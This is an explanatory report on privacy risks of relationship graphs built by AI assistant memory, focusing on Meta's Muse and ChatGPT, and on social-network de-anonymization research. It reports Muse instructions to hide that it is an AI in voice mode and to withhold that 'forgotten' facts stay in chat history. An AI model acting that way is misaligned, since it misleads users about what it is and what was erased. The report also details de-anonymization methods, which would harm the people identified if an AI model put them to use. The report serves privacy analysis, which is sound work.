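# Relationship graphs built by AI assistants: leakage, manipulation and misuse

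## What a relationship graph is and who appears in it

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as writing an email or booking a table. Early assistants had no memory, which here means information that an assistant stores from past conversations or connected accounts and uses later. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) dates the change to February 2024, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a log of saved memories that users could read and edit. By April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on every past conversation, and Google, xAI and Anthropic added memory to their own assistants between February and August of that year.

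Many assistants can also read a user's email, messages and calendar. *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, by the campaign group Privacy International, explains why with the example of an assistant that needs the calendar, the contact list and a messaging app to book a restaurant and invite the user's book club. Most of the information in those accounts concerns other people. An assistant that stores information about its user therefore also builds a relationship graph, which is a record of the people the user knows, facts about each of them, and their ties to the user and to one another.

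In mathematics, a graph is a set of points and the lines between them. In a relationship graph, each point, or node, stands for a person, and each line, or edge, stands for a tie between two people, usually with a label such as "sister of". Attributes are facts attached to a node or an edge, such as a birthday, an illness or the year a friendship began. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), a research design for assistant memory, includes a "social memory" of this kind, with people and organisations as nodes and edges such as friendOf and reportsTo. Each node also has a sensitivity score and a note of where the information came from. A product can store the same content in plain sentences, as Meta's Muse does in its pages on the people in a user's life. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that these pages cover how people met, their disputes and the "tensions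 and alliances" among them.

An address book holds much less than a relationship graph. It lists names and ways of reaching people, though Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, noticed that people often use the "organisation" field to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder". It has no place for closeness, history, a quarrel or an unpaid debt, and it leaves out ties between the people listed. An owner and four contacts make ten possible pairs, only four of which include the owner. For a user with 300 contacts, there are 44,850 possible pairs among the contacts themselves.

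### Joan's graph

Take an invented user, Joan, who has connected her email, messages and calendar to an assistant. Four of her contacts might look like this. (A contact is anyone described in someone else's graph, whether or not they use the assistant.)

| Contact | Tie to Joan | Stored facts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Sister; they talk most days | Severe peanut allergy; has owed Joan £2,000 since last winter and avoids the subject | Joan's chats with the assistant |
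| Graham | Manager since 2023; cordial | Decides on Joan's promotion in January; answers fastest when the finance director is copied in | Work email |
| Owen | Former partner; they separated in 2025 | Disputes the deposit on their old flat; new address; plays football on Thursday evenings | Messages; a removal firm's invoice |
| Farah | Friend since university | Has lymphoma, with treatment every other Tuesday; has told almost nobody | Messages; calendar |

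Two more edges don't involve Joan. Farah reports to Graham, and Ruth is still in touch with Owen. Joan typed only the allergy and the loan into the assistant, and the rest came from her accounts.

### How an assistant builds one

The most detailed descriptions of the process come from research prototypes, and commercial assistants may differ from them in the particulars.

To build a relationship graph, an assistant first reads records of the user's conversations and activities. *EP-Mem*, a memory design by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), converts private chats, group conversations, social media posts, emails and notifications into one format, and splits group conversations into two-person exchanges. *MemoProAgent* (2026) uses a running series of captions describing the user's day, and starts a new event whenever more than 60 seconds pass between captions.

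Next, a language model picks out people and facts. It commonly writes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ruth, allergic to, peanuts). The extraction prompt in *HGP* (2026), a memory system that runs on the user's own device, also calls for a confidence score. A plain statement like "I live in Shanghai" scores between 0.90 and 1.00, while something the text only implies scores between 0.70 and 0.89. On that scale, Ruth's allergy would score high, but her contact with Owen would score lower if the model inferred it from a passing remark about seeing him at a wedding.

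An assistant's designers decide how much it records about other people. The *HGP* prompt restricts extraction to the user's own profile, so other people appear only through their ties to the user. *Life-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that answer questions about a user's personal photos, uses a prompt that tells the model to find all pairs of people and infer every possible relationship between them. Joan's assistant would store that Farah is her friend under either prompt, but only the *Life-Bench* prompt would lead it to also store that Farah works for Graham, the relationship that makes Farah's illness dangerous to mention.

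The assistant then has to merge different mentions of the same person, so that "Ruth", "my sister" and the name in an email header all lead to one node. *MemoProAgent* represents each name as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for expressions with similar meanings, and links names with similar embeddings as synonyms. It also removes duplicates, and from each batch of 40 events it keeps only lasting information, such as habits, dietary and safety constraints, relationships and recurring intentions.

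A relationship graph can attach facts to the wrong person. In a study by Radway and colleagues, 465 participants ran an app on their own phones that passed their data to a language model and showed them what the model inferred. About 12% of the errors that participants explained were true of somebody else. One participant wrote, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." The app was a profiling tool, but an assistant that reads the same calendar and contact list has the same difficulty telling whom a fact describes.

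Ireri explains that this kind of memory is stored in files outside the model, whereas what a model learns in training is stored in its weights. The user can therefore inspect or correct the record without retraining the model, if the provider allows it. A thief can also copy the files without accessing the model. Users may not realize that such files exist. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed the memory lasted for only one conversation, others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data, and several said they did not know how it worked.

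The last step is retrieval. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software scores the stored items by how well they match the current task and gives the model the best matches. *EP-Mem* computes the score as *s* = α*s*₁ + β*s*₂, where *s*₁ is the memory system's ordinary relevance score, *s*₂ measures the match to a particular event, and the two weights add up to 1. If Joan asks for a dinner menu for her family, Ruth's allergy should score high and Owen's football should not. A relevance score doesn't measure whether the person reading the answer should have the information, and *EP-Mem* adds a separate check for that.

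### The parties

Joan is the user, who runs the assistant, connects the accounts and gives the instructions. Ruth, Graham, Owen and Farah are contacts. Owen may never have opened the app. Farah may use the same one, in which case her assistant keeps its own record of Joan, and the two records may differ on how close Joan and Farah are. The provider is the company that runs the assistant, and it decides what the assistant records by default. An outside attacker is anyone with no right to the graph who tries to read it, copy it or change it. These roles can overlap. If Owen sent Joan an email worded to trick her assistant into revealing her plans, he would be both a contact and an attacker.

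Researchers have paid little attention to contacts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that came to involve others. They coded 123 roles that these other people played. In 100 of them, the person used the assistant or dealt with it directly, for instance by receiving a message it had written. Only eight were roles of people who were involved because someone else's accounts contained information about them, as is the case for most contacts.

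### What the graph is good for

Relationship graphs have everyday benefits. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. For Ruth this is a matter of safety, so she would probably want Joan's assistant to record hers. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed valued an assistant's memory because it saved them from repeating themselves and made answers fit their needs better. Much of keeping up with people is remembering small facts that are easy to forget, such as whose turn it is to visit or who has an operation next week.

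A record of relationships can also protect the people in it. An assistant that doesn't know who Graham is to Farah has no particular reason to keep her diagnosis out of an email to him. Sun and colleagues built *EP-Mem* on this reasoning. Their additions raised the share of correct decisions about what to disclose from 22% to 68% on a test they devised around long-running Chinese-language social conversations, though about one decision in three was still wrong. The result suggests that deleting all records of who knows whom would make some leaks more likely.

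### Three risks

Leakage means that information in the graph reaches someone who should not have it. A thief may take it, or the assistant may send it to the wrong person without any attack. Privacy International argues that assistants are valuable targets because they gather data from many services and hold access to those services. It also points out that the combined data can be more valuable than its parts. A music app may have a record of someone playing sad songs, and an assistant can combine that with the texts the person received the same evening and who sent them. In Joan's case, a single stolen file would expose Farah's illness, Ruth's debt and Owen's address, though none of them had given the assistant any information.

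The second risk is deception or persuasion. Whoever holds the graph can see which people Joan trusts and what she is thinking about. A fraudster could write to her in Graham's name in early January, mention the promotion and copy in a false finance director. The same fraudster could write to Ruth as Joan and ask her to repay the £2,000 into a new account. The assistant itself could also persuade Joan, without lying, because it talks to her every day and can draw on the graph. Ireri is concerned that memory improves personalisation, the fitting of a message to its recipient, and that personalisation makes a message more persuasive.

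Misuse by the user requires no theft or malfunction. Joan is allowed to ask her assistant where Owen lives now, which evenings he goes out and what her sister has been telling him. Privacy International warns that assistants could turn into "the next generation of stalkerware", meaning software that people use to secretly track a partner or former partner. Passwords and encryption help against thieves, but they can't protect Owen if the threat is Joan, because she is the logged-in user.

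### Why Joan's permission is not enough

Providers generally ask the user for consent. Farah could refuse every app access to her phone and still appear in Joan's graph, because Joan let the assistant read two years of messages between them. When one person's privacy depends on what others disclose, it is called interdependent privacy.

Of the inferences that Radway and colleagues' app drew from participants' phones, 23.9% concerned "the user or someone close to them" and 9.6% concerned family or a relationship, with some overlap. Participants rated about half of all the inferences fully accurate. The app inferred a link to addiction recovery from one participant's phone, and the participant objected that this might reveal which of their acquaintances were in recovery. The app saw at most ten photos per phone and no email, so an assistant with access to a full mailbox has far more to work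 from. In a 2026 study by Kim and Lee, which Chen and colleagues reviewed, agents combined traces scattered across messages, emails, calendars and documents into sensitive inferences about people the user knew.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission to read a shared calendar from permission to infer another participant's emotional state or store their private information. The paper proposes that each record identify the other people involved, the source of any claim about a relationship, and the authority each person has over it. Joan's assistant would then have to note that Farah's diagnosis came from Farah and that connecting the calendar gave Joan no authority to pass it on.

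The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Sun and colleagues adopt, offers a way to judge such cases. It holds that information can move between people while respecting privacy, as long as it follows the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Farah told Joan about the lymphoma as a friend, which fit those norms. If the fact reaches Graham, that violates them, even though it is true and nobody broke into anything to get it.

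Suppose Joan asks her assistant to email Graham and move a team day that falls on one of Farah's treatment Tuesdays. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a set of privacy tests for assistants that deal with one another on behalf of their users, includes instructions for a similar situation, in which a friend cannot go hiking because of chemotherapy. The instructions class giving that reason as excessive and recommend saying only which weekend would suit her better. Joan's assistant could likewise propose Wednesday without mentioning Farah. This is difficult because the graph combines things people said in separate settings. Ireri observes that we are known differently in each of our relationships, and that a general-purpose assistant blurs the boundaries between them.

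*EP-Mem* tries to restore them with a policy file that gives each contact a trust level, which can differ between life and work, and each kind of information a default audience. Exceptions can add or remove individual people, and if two exceptions conflict, the one that prohibits sharing applies. Joan could restrict information about friends' health to her closest circle and place Graham well outside it. Sun and colleagues hold that only the user should define these relationships. That rule is sensible for Joan's own secrets but less so for Farah's. The system can detect an explicit request for confidentiality in a conversation, so a message from Farah saying "not a word at work" could block Graham automatically. If Farah only said it over coffee, her protection depends on Joan remembering to enter it.

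## Meta's Muse and its page for every person in a user's life

Muse is an AI assistant, or "personal agent", from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It can fill in web forms, negotiate over a bill and keep working after the user closes the app. Journalists have read the instructions Meta gives it for keeping notes on the people in a user's life, and these instructions are the most direct public evidence of how a consumer product builds a relationship graph.

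Meta introduced Muse on 8 September 2026 and began releasing it in the United States the same day, for iPhones, Android phones and the web. Staff had been trusting Muse with their own inboxes and calendars since early that year, which "didn't always work out as planned", according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a technical account from inside the company (Sheasha, 2026).

Figures for Muse's use differ because they count different things. On 6 October TIME reported that Muse had 4 million users, but linked the number to a report in The Information whose title refers to more than 3 million weekly users. TIME also reported over 5 million downloads. Downloads include people who open the app once and give up, so the figures may all be right, and the weekly figure is the best guide to how many people have Muse working on their accounts. The number of people it keeps notes on must be far larger.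 If each weekly user had pages on only 50 people, there would be 150 million pages, though many people would be the subject of several.

Muse needs access to a user's accounts to be of much use. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among them. Sheasha adds cars and Meta's own Instagram and Facebook, and explains that Muse can write its own connector, a software link to an outside service, if the service offers a standard way for programs to connect. Users decide what to connect, and they can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. This setting prevents Muse from sending unwanted emails in the name of Joan, the invented user from the previous section, but Muse can still learn about her friend Farah's illness by reading Joan's email.

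### What Muse writes about each person

AI safety researcher Karan Joshi extracted Muse's internal prompts, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's requests, and shared them with WIRED. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays WIRED's findings, Meta instructs Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life". The instruction covers family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user follows, so Muse could keep a page on somebody the user has never met. Muse uses the pages as private notes and updates them every hour.

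TIME reviewed Muse's instructions separately and found the same hourly routine. It reports that Muse draws on the people a user mentions in chats and on the messages and emails Muse has read. Joshi seems to have extracted the instructions without breaking into anything. TIME found them in files and session logs that any user can open through Muse's file browser, and Meta has said it intends users to have this access.

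A page may start out "sparse", as Muse's documentation puts it, and fill up over time under six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. According to Tech Times, the details Muse should look for include where people live and what they do, birthdays and anniversaries, past trips, conflicts the two have resolved, and ongoing matters such as a house move or a shared savings goal. Muse should also record how close two people are, what their relationship is based on, how they behave towards each other and what the relationship seems to need. Under Strengthening, it suggests ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters and subjects to follow up.

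If Joan used Muse, its page on her sister Ruth might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Heading | Possible entry for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Facts | Joan's sister; severe peanut allergy; still in touch with Joan's former partner, Owen |
| History | Walking holiday together in 2024; quarrelled over their mother's house, since resolved |
| The relationship | Very close, talk most days; some strain over money since last winter |
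| In common | Cooking; a childhood in the same small town |
| Open Threads | The £2,000 loan, which Ruth avoids discussing |
| Strengthening | Ask about her new job before raising the loan |

Ruth could confirm the allergy, but the entries under "The relationship" and "Strengthening" are a language model's opinion of how two sisters get on and what one of them should do about it. Ruth may never learn of that opinion, though it could shape the next message she gets from Joan.

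Meta instructs Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This matters because language models make things up, but it is the only limit on a page's contents that Tech Times reports, and it does not address confidentiality. The rule would allow Muse to record Farah's lymphoma, because the diagnosis is true and well supported. It also can't prevent every error, because a model working entirely from real evidence can still attach a true fact to the wrong person, as the app in Radway and colleagues' study did.

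Muse also takes notes on relationships that don't involve the user. TIME found that its instructions refer to "tensions and alliances" within a whole social group. Like the *Life-Bench* prompt, these instructions could lead Joan's Muse to note that Farah reports to Graham, Joan's manager, and that Ruth sees Owen.

Both outlets relied mainly on instructions, which show what Meta wants Muse to write. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings. Only a sample of real pages would show how full an ordinary user's pages are and how often they are wrong.

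### What Muse writes about its user

Muse also keeps notes on the user, and these have more to do with persuasion. TIME found that Muse analyses the day's conversations every night. It tries to infer the user's goals, including any the user has "not said out loud", and records which nudges (short messages prompting the user to do something) work. One of Muse's prompts gives the example, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM".

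Such a note can help the user. If Joan keeps meaning to ring Ruth but ignores every reminder that arrives during working hours, Muse could remind her at ten in the evening instead. The same note would be just as useful for getting her to buy something. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was exploring "commerce opportunities" within Muse as a source of revenue. The instructions that TIME describes show that Muse stores observations about when a person is most likely to act on a nudge alongside its pages on the people that person cares about. They don't show Meta using the notes to sell, or how much the nudges change what people do.

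Meta also tells Muse to build its own relationship with the user. Muse should adapt how it talks and pick up inside jokes and memorable phrases, so that the relationship "feels continuous". TIME quotes the instruction "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone." In voice mode Muse must never call itself an AI and should avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions. People tell a friend things about other friends that they would not type into a form, so the more Muse resembles a friend, the more Joan is likely to tell it about contacts like Farah and Ruth.

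### Where the pages are kept

Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a software version of a separate computer. Sheasha calls this machine the "system of record" for everything a user puts into Muse, and Meta promises that no one else's agent can reach it. If Joan and Farah both used Muse, each would have a page about the other, stored on separate machines, and neither agent could read the other's notes.

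Meta keeps Muse, its tools and the user's workspace in a closed compartment of the machine. Security services run outside it, including Sentinel, which controls what Muse may do on the internet. Passwords and payment details also stay outside, in storage that lets Muse use them without seeing them. Meta can't hide the pages on people from Muse, because Muse has to read and rewrite them. The pages are probably in the workspace, since users can open Muse's files in its file browser. Sheasha expects that part of the machine to handle untrusted material, such as email from strangers.

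The machine keeps each user's data separate from other users' data, but Meta still receives some of it. Muse sends what Sheasha calls "limited data" out of the machine for inference (running the model to produce each answer) and telemetry (measurements of how the software performs). When Joan asks what to cook for Ruth, Muse presumably has to send the note about peanuts along with the question.

Information about other people can also leave Muse through training. Axios reports that Meta may use people's queries to its models by default, and that users can turn this off. Meta describes the setting as an opt-out from having their interactions used to train its AI models. Only the user can opt out, so if Joan leaves the default in place and asks Muse how to support her friend Farah through lymphoma treatment, Meta may train on the question, and Farah has no setting to prevent it.

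Muse also passes on what it learns about being a good assistant. Its instructions describe agents on many virtual machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing users' names and other identifying details. A spokesperson told TIME that Meta de-identifies the lessons and uses them to improve the product as a whole, and that they don't pass directly from one user's machine to another. Both descriptions can be true if the lessons go through Meta. Meta's launch announcement mentions the training opt-out but not the lessons, so users can't tell from it whether opting out also stops the sharing of lessons.

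What the lessons could expose depends on their content. A lesson that short reminders work best late in the evening identifies nobody. A lesson about helping a user whose friend is hiding an illness from a manager would be riskier, even with the names removed, because anyone who knows the people involved could recognize them from the circumstances. Muse removes the identifying details itself, so the protection depends on a language model correctly judging which details might identify someone.

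Meta has promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the contents. Meta said it would arrive "later this year", and Axios reported a target of the end of 2026. On 6 October TIME found that the option was not yet available. This encryption would protect Ruth's page from Meta's employees and from a thief who copied Meta's disks, but not from Joan, who would hold the key.

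### What "forget" erases

Meta tells users that they can always ask Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. They can also wipe its memories or disconnect a service. But forgetting a fact does not necessarily erase the message where the user first shared it. TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to tell users the original message may still be visible in the chat, and adds, "do not frame that as something Muse failed to erase".

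The limit is reasonable, because people expect their chat history to stay intact and would be surprised if an assistant deleted old messages whenever it dropped a fact. Failing to tell users about it is harder to defend. Someone who asks an assistant to forget a friend's diagnosis is usually trying to make sure that nobody finds it there, and to do that properly they need to know that the chat history still contains a copy.

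Connected accounts make forgetting harder still. Suppose Joan tells Muse to forget Farah's lymphoma but leaves her messages connected. Muse can still read the messages that revealed it, and it updates its pages every hour. To avoid learning the fact again, an assistant would need either to ignore old messages or to keep a record of what it must not store, and that record would itself point to the secret. Deleting the page also can't undo any training that has already happened.

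Users can also ask Muse to export a copy of its files so they can inspect them or move to another service. Joan can therefore copy her pages about Owen and Ruth from Meta's cloud to a laptop, where Sentinel and the virtual machine don't protect the copy.

### Meta's case and its critics

Meta's first argument for the design is that it makes Muse useful, because Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restriction. Explaining the pages to TIME, a Meta spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share", in order to help. Eli Tan, writing in the New York Times, called Muse the "most useful AI app I had ever used".

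The company also says that users choose which apps to connect and how much access each one gets, and can change these choices at any time. It says Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Axios adds that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that they had avoided making Muse ask for approval of every small action, because people who get constant requests start to approve them without reading.

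David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote that Meta wants users to be able to see the files Muse writes "while it thinks about how to serve you better". Meta deserves some credit for this openness. It would not have left its instructions for keeping notes on people in the file browser if it had wanted to hide them, and the public knows about the six headings partly because it left them there.

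Finally, Meta says that Muse does not share conversations or the data on a user's machine with the company's ad systems, and there is no advertising inside Muse. Subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month help cover the cost of the heaviest users, while Wang expects the free version to be enough for most people. Keeping Muse separate from advertising is a real restriction for a company that makes its money from targeted ads, but the promise about where data goes leaves open what Muse itself may recommend.

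Critics accept most of these facts but object to their combined effect. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, argues that people who sign up give away the privacy of their friends and family along with their own. The spokesperson's phrase "that you choose to share" is weak here because Joan chose to connect her messages, not to share each fact in them about Farah. Only Joan can use the controls that Meta lists.

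Tech Times quotes Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warning that AI systems draw inferences about us "correctly or incorrectly, both concerning for different reasons", and piece things together from other sources. A wrong inference on a page could lead Muse to give Joan bad advice about her sister, while a correct one could reveal something that Ruth had taken care not to say. Véliz also says that people give AI systems much more information than they get back about the systems. Meta's open files reduce this imbalance for users who look for them, though TIME doubts that most users know the files exist. The files don't reduce it for contacts, who can't open them.

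Joshi objects to the purpose. Reading the prompts gave him the impression that Meta wants to understand a user's relationships with real people, which he described as "trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy". Meta would probably agree that Muse tries to know users like a friend, but dispute that this is creepy. A human friend who knew as much about Joan would also know Ruth and have some loyalty to her, whereas Muse works for Joan and Meta runs it.

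Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a security flaw that could have given a user access to sensitive internal databases. Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether the user could also have accessed the pages on friends and family.

One possible defence of Muse, that its pages contain nothing new, works for single facts but less well for a whole page. Farah's messages were already on Joan's phone, and Joan could always have reread them, but assembling a page used to take hours of searching that hardly anyone would do without a strong motive. Muse does this for everybody in the user's life, whether or not the user has any interest in them, and adds judgements that appear in none of the messages. A thief who gets the pages also avoids the hours of searching.

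### How ChatGPT's memory compares

The best evidence on what a commercial assistant stores concerns ChatGPT. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations with it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Participants obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. The researchers searched the records for calls to ChatGPT's memory tool and found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

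Of the entries, 84, or 4%, followed a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", so they would have missed requests with unusual wording. They may also have missed some in other languages, because the phrases they list are in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the true share would have to be far higher than 4% to change the conclusion that these users mostly weren't deciding what ChatGPT remembered.

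Dash and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the contents. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. It labelled 52% as containing psychological information, such as a person's wishes, intentions or fears. Although only 7% of entries contained specially protected data, 54% of participants had at least one such fact in memory, and 35% had something about their health. The psychological labels are more dependable than the personal data labels. On samples that the researchers labelled by hand, they agreed with the model 93% of the time about psychological content but only 74% of the time about personal data.

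OpenAI's stated policy is stricter than the practice these results suggest. According to the documents that Dash and colleagues examined, ChatGPT may save details that seem useful for future conversations without being asked. However, it should not store sensitive data such as race, religion or health unless the user explicitly requests it. Roughly 140 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were labelled sensitive. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a request. The true number could be lower or higher because of labelling errors.

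The entries were mostly faithful to what people had typed. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and another 14% as logical inferences. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of those came from uploaded files that the judge could not see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably right. A similar guess about a contact would be harder to catch, because the contact, who could best correct it, never sees the entry.

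The study was about users and does not count entries about other people. Names appear in 41% of the entries with personal data, but the paper does not separate the user's name from those of friends or relatives. Its findings therefore apply only partly to relationship graphs. They show that an assistant can store sensitive facts despite a policy against it, so any provider's written rules, including Meta's, may not accurately describe what is in its files.

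The two companies' rules also differ in whether they aim to collect facts about other people. OpenAI's policy classes information by topic, so a rule against storing health data, if ChatGPT followed it, would keep both Farah's lymphoma and any illness of Joan's out of the memory ChatGPT keeps for Joan. ChatGPT stores facts about other people when they happen to seem useful to a conversation, whereas Meta tells Muse to keep a page on every person, fill it from connected accounts and return to it each hour.

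That difference limits what a careful user can do. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns people when a question might create a sensitive memory and suggests a more general wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on only 36 questions, the model rated at least 94% of the new versions more private, and the answers stayed about as useful. Joan could protect Farah in the same way by leaving out her name when asking ChatGPT how to support a friend through cancer treatment. This precaution would achieve little with Muse, because Farah's own messages already contain her name and diagnosis.

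## Social-network studies: what friends reveal about a person

Leaving Farah's name out of a question protects her only if nothing else in the question could identify her. Social-network researchers tested precautions like this one long before assistants had memory. They found that a person's ties can identify them in data that contains no names, and that their friends' traits can suggest things they have never disclosed. Almost all of this work concerns networks such as Twitter and Facebook, so its findings apply only partly to graphs built by assistants.

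A list of ties between people can be sensitive even without names or messages. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, point out that one phone call between two people may mean little, while a pattern of calls can indicate a romance or a business deal. They also mention a network of sexual relationships among almost 1,000 pupils at an American high school, which was published without the pupils' names. Anyone who identified a pupil's node could still count that pupil's partners. If Joan and Owen exchanged forty messages a day until one week in 2025 and almost none afterwards, the counts alone would suggest a separation.

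Companies and researchers used to anonymise networks by replacing each name with a random number and leaving the ties unchanged. Phone companies shared the call records of millions of customers with researchers in this form, and social networks gave advertisers similar data.

### Matching a nameless network to a named one

Narayanan and Shmatikov showed how an attacker could de-anonymise a social network, or restore the names that had been removed from it. The attacker needs a second network that has names and includes some of the same people, perhaps copied from a public website. The attack uses only information about who has a tie to whom.

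The attack begins with "seeds", a few people whom the attacker can find in both networks. An attacker might get seeds from their own account, from a stolen phone or by paying a handful of users. One method uses four people who all know one another. If the attacker knows roughly how many contacts each person has and how many each pair shares, a program can search the anonymized network for the only group of four that fits.

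The attack then spreads outward from the seeds. Suppose the attacker has already found Joan and Graham in both networks and wants to find Farah, who has ties to both of them in the named network. The program scores each unidentified node by dividing the number of its ties to Farah's known neighbours by the square root of its total number of ties. The published version also accounts for the direction of each tie. Three candidates might score as follows.

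| Nameless node | Ties to Joan and Graham | All ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | 2 | 4 | 2/√4 = 1.0 |
| 377 | 1 | 4 | 1/√4 = 0.5 |
| 90 | 2 | 100 | 2/√100 = 0.2 |

Node 812 ranks first. Node 90 also has ties to both Joan and Graham, but this is weak evidence because it has ties to so many people. Dividing by the square root accounts for that.

The program accepts the best candidate only if its score stands out from the rest. It divides the gap between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, which here gives 0.5/0.33, or about 1.5. If the result is above the attacker's chosen threshold, the program runs the comparison in reverse, looking for node 812's best match in the named network. If that match is Farah, the program records it and uses her as a known person to help identify her friends. The program also revisits earlier matches as it matches more people,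 because it makes most of its mistakes at the start, when it has few known people to use.

How far the matching spreads depends heavily on the number of seeds. In trials on pairs of networks with more than 100,000 members each, it stopped after a few dozen correct matches when there were too few seeds, but continued through much of the network when there were enough. Most of the change came between 15 and 45 seeds, though Narayanan and Shmatikov caution that the number needed depends on the network.

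For their main experiment, they used ties they had collected from two real sites in late 2007 and early 2008. The named network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with 3.3 million users and 53 million ties, and the nameless one was Twitter, with 224,000 users and 8.5 million ties. They supplied 150 seeds. To check the results, they used about 27,000 people whose usernames or real names matched on the two sites, information they did not give the program.

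The program identified 30.8% of these people correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and made no match for the other 57%. These percentages give more weight to people with many ties. The paper describes the result as a 12% error rate, but that is a share of all these people, including those the program left unmatched. About 28% of the matches it made were wrong. In 41% of the wrong matches, the program chose somebody with a direct tie to the right person, so a human investigator might be able to find the right person from there.

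The success rate is still remarkable, because fewer than 15% of these people's ties appeared in both networks. The rate may not hold for everyone, since people who use the same distinctive name on two sites could be unusually keen users and easier to find. Later methods rely less on seeds, the matches known at the start. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) trained a program to recognize matching nodes, and its success did not depend on having a critical number of seeds.

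Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, had earlier described an attack that begins before the network data is released. The attacker opens a few accounts, connects them to one another in a random pattern and links them to the people they want to find. When the network is published without names, the attacker looks for the pattern and follows its links to the targets. In a simulation on LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million users in the network they studied, seven planted accounts were enough to identify an average of 70 people and determine which of the 2,415 possible pairs among them were linked.

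Backstrom and colleagues also found a similar method that didn't require planting anything. Groups of three or four friends could often find themselves in the network with names removed by pooling what they knew about their own ties. They could then sometimes identify other people they knew, though usually not many. Nobody could detect this, because the friends had only used the site normally and then looked at the data.

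### What language models add

Matching people by their ties requires two networks in a similar form, but a language model can match people from ordinary writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that does this in four steps. A model first summarizes the facts in someone's posts that might identify them, such as jobs, places and interests. The system turns the summary into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles in a large collection. A model then compares the best candidates and chooses one. Finally, the system uses a confidence score to decide whether to name that person or give no answer.

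The researchers tested the system on 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. After they removed names and links from the accounts, the system had to find each person among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. When they set it to be right in 99% of its answers, it found 45.1% of the people. For comparison, they adapted another attack by Narayanan and Shmatikov, an older one on film ratings published by Netflix, and it found 0.1%. That attack used ratings rather than social ties, so the comparison does not show whether text works better than ties.

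Lermen and colleagues also gave profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 a profile. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues but would have needed hours for each person. The researchers had removed LinkedIn links from these users' profiles, but the users had all posted those links publicly, so they had not been trying to hide. A fairer test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent named 9 of 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and 2 incorrectly. It refused or gave no answer for the rest.

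Social ties may have contributed to these results. When the researchers removed identifying details from the Hacker News profiles, their rules allowed them to keep the names of people connected to the account's owner, because they considered each name too broad to identify the owner by itself. Several names together could narrow the search considerably, since very few people have, for example, worked with both Graham and Farah and also gone to school with Ruth.

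The system identified people much more often when it had more to compare. In a test on Reddit, it tried to link two sets of film reviews by the same person. When set to be right in 90% of its answers, it linked 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

This is a concern for assistants because a person page is already a summary of identifying facts. Someone who obtained Muse's page on Farah with her name deleted could skip the first step of the attack, because the page would list her job, her friends, her recent trips and the days of her treatment. No one has tested this on real person pages, but the Reddit result suggests that a fuller page would make her easier to find.

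### Guessing a trait from a person's friends

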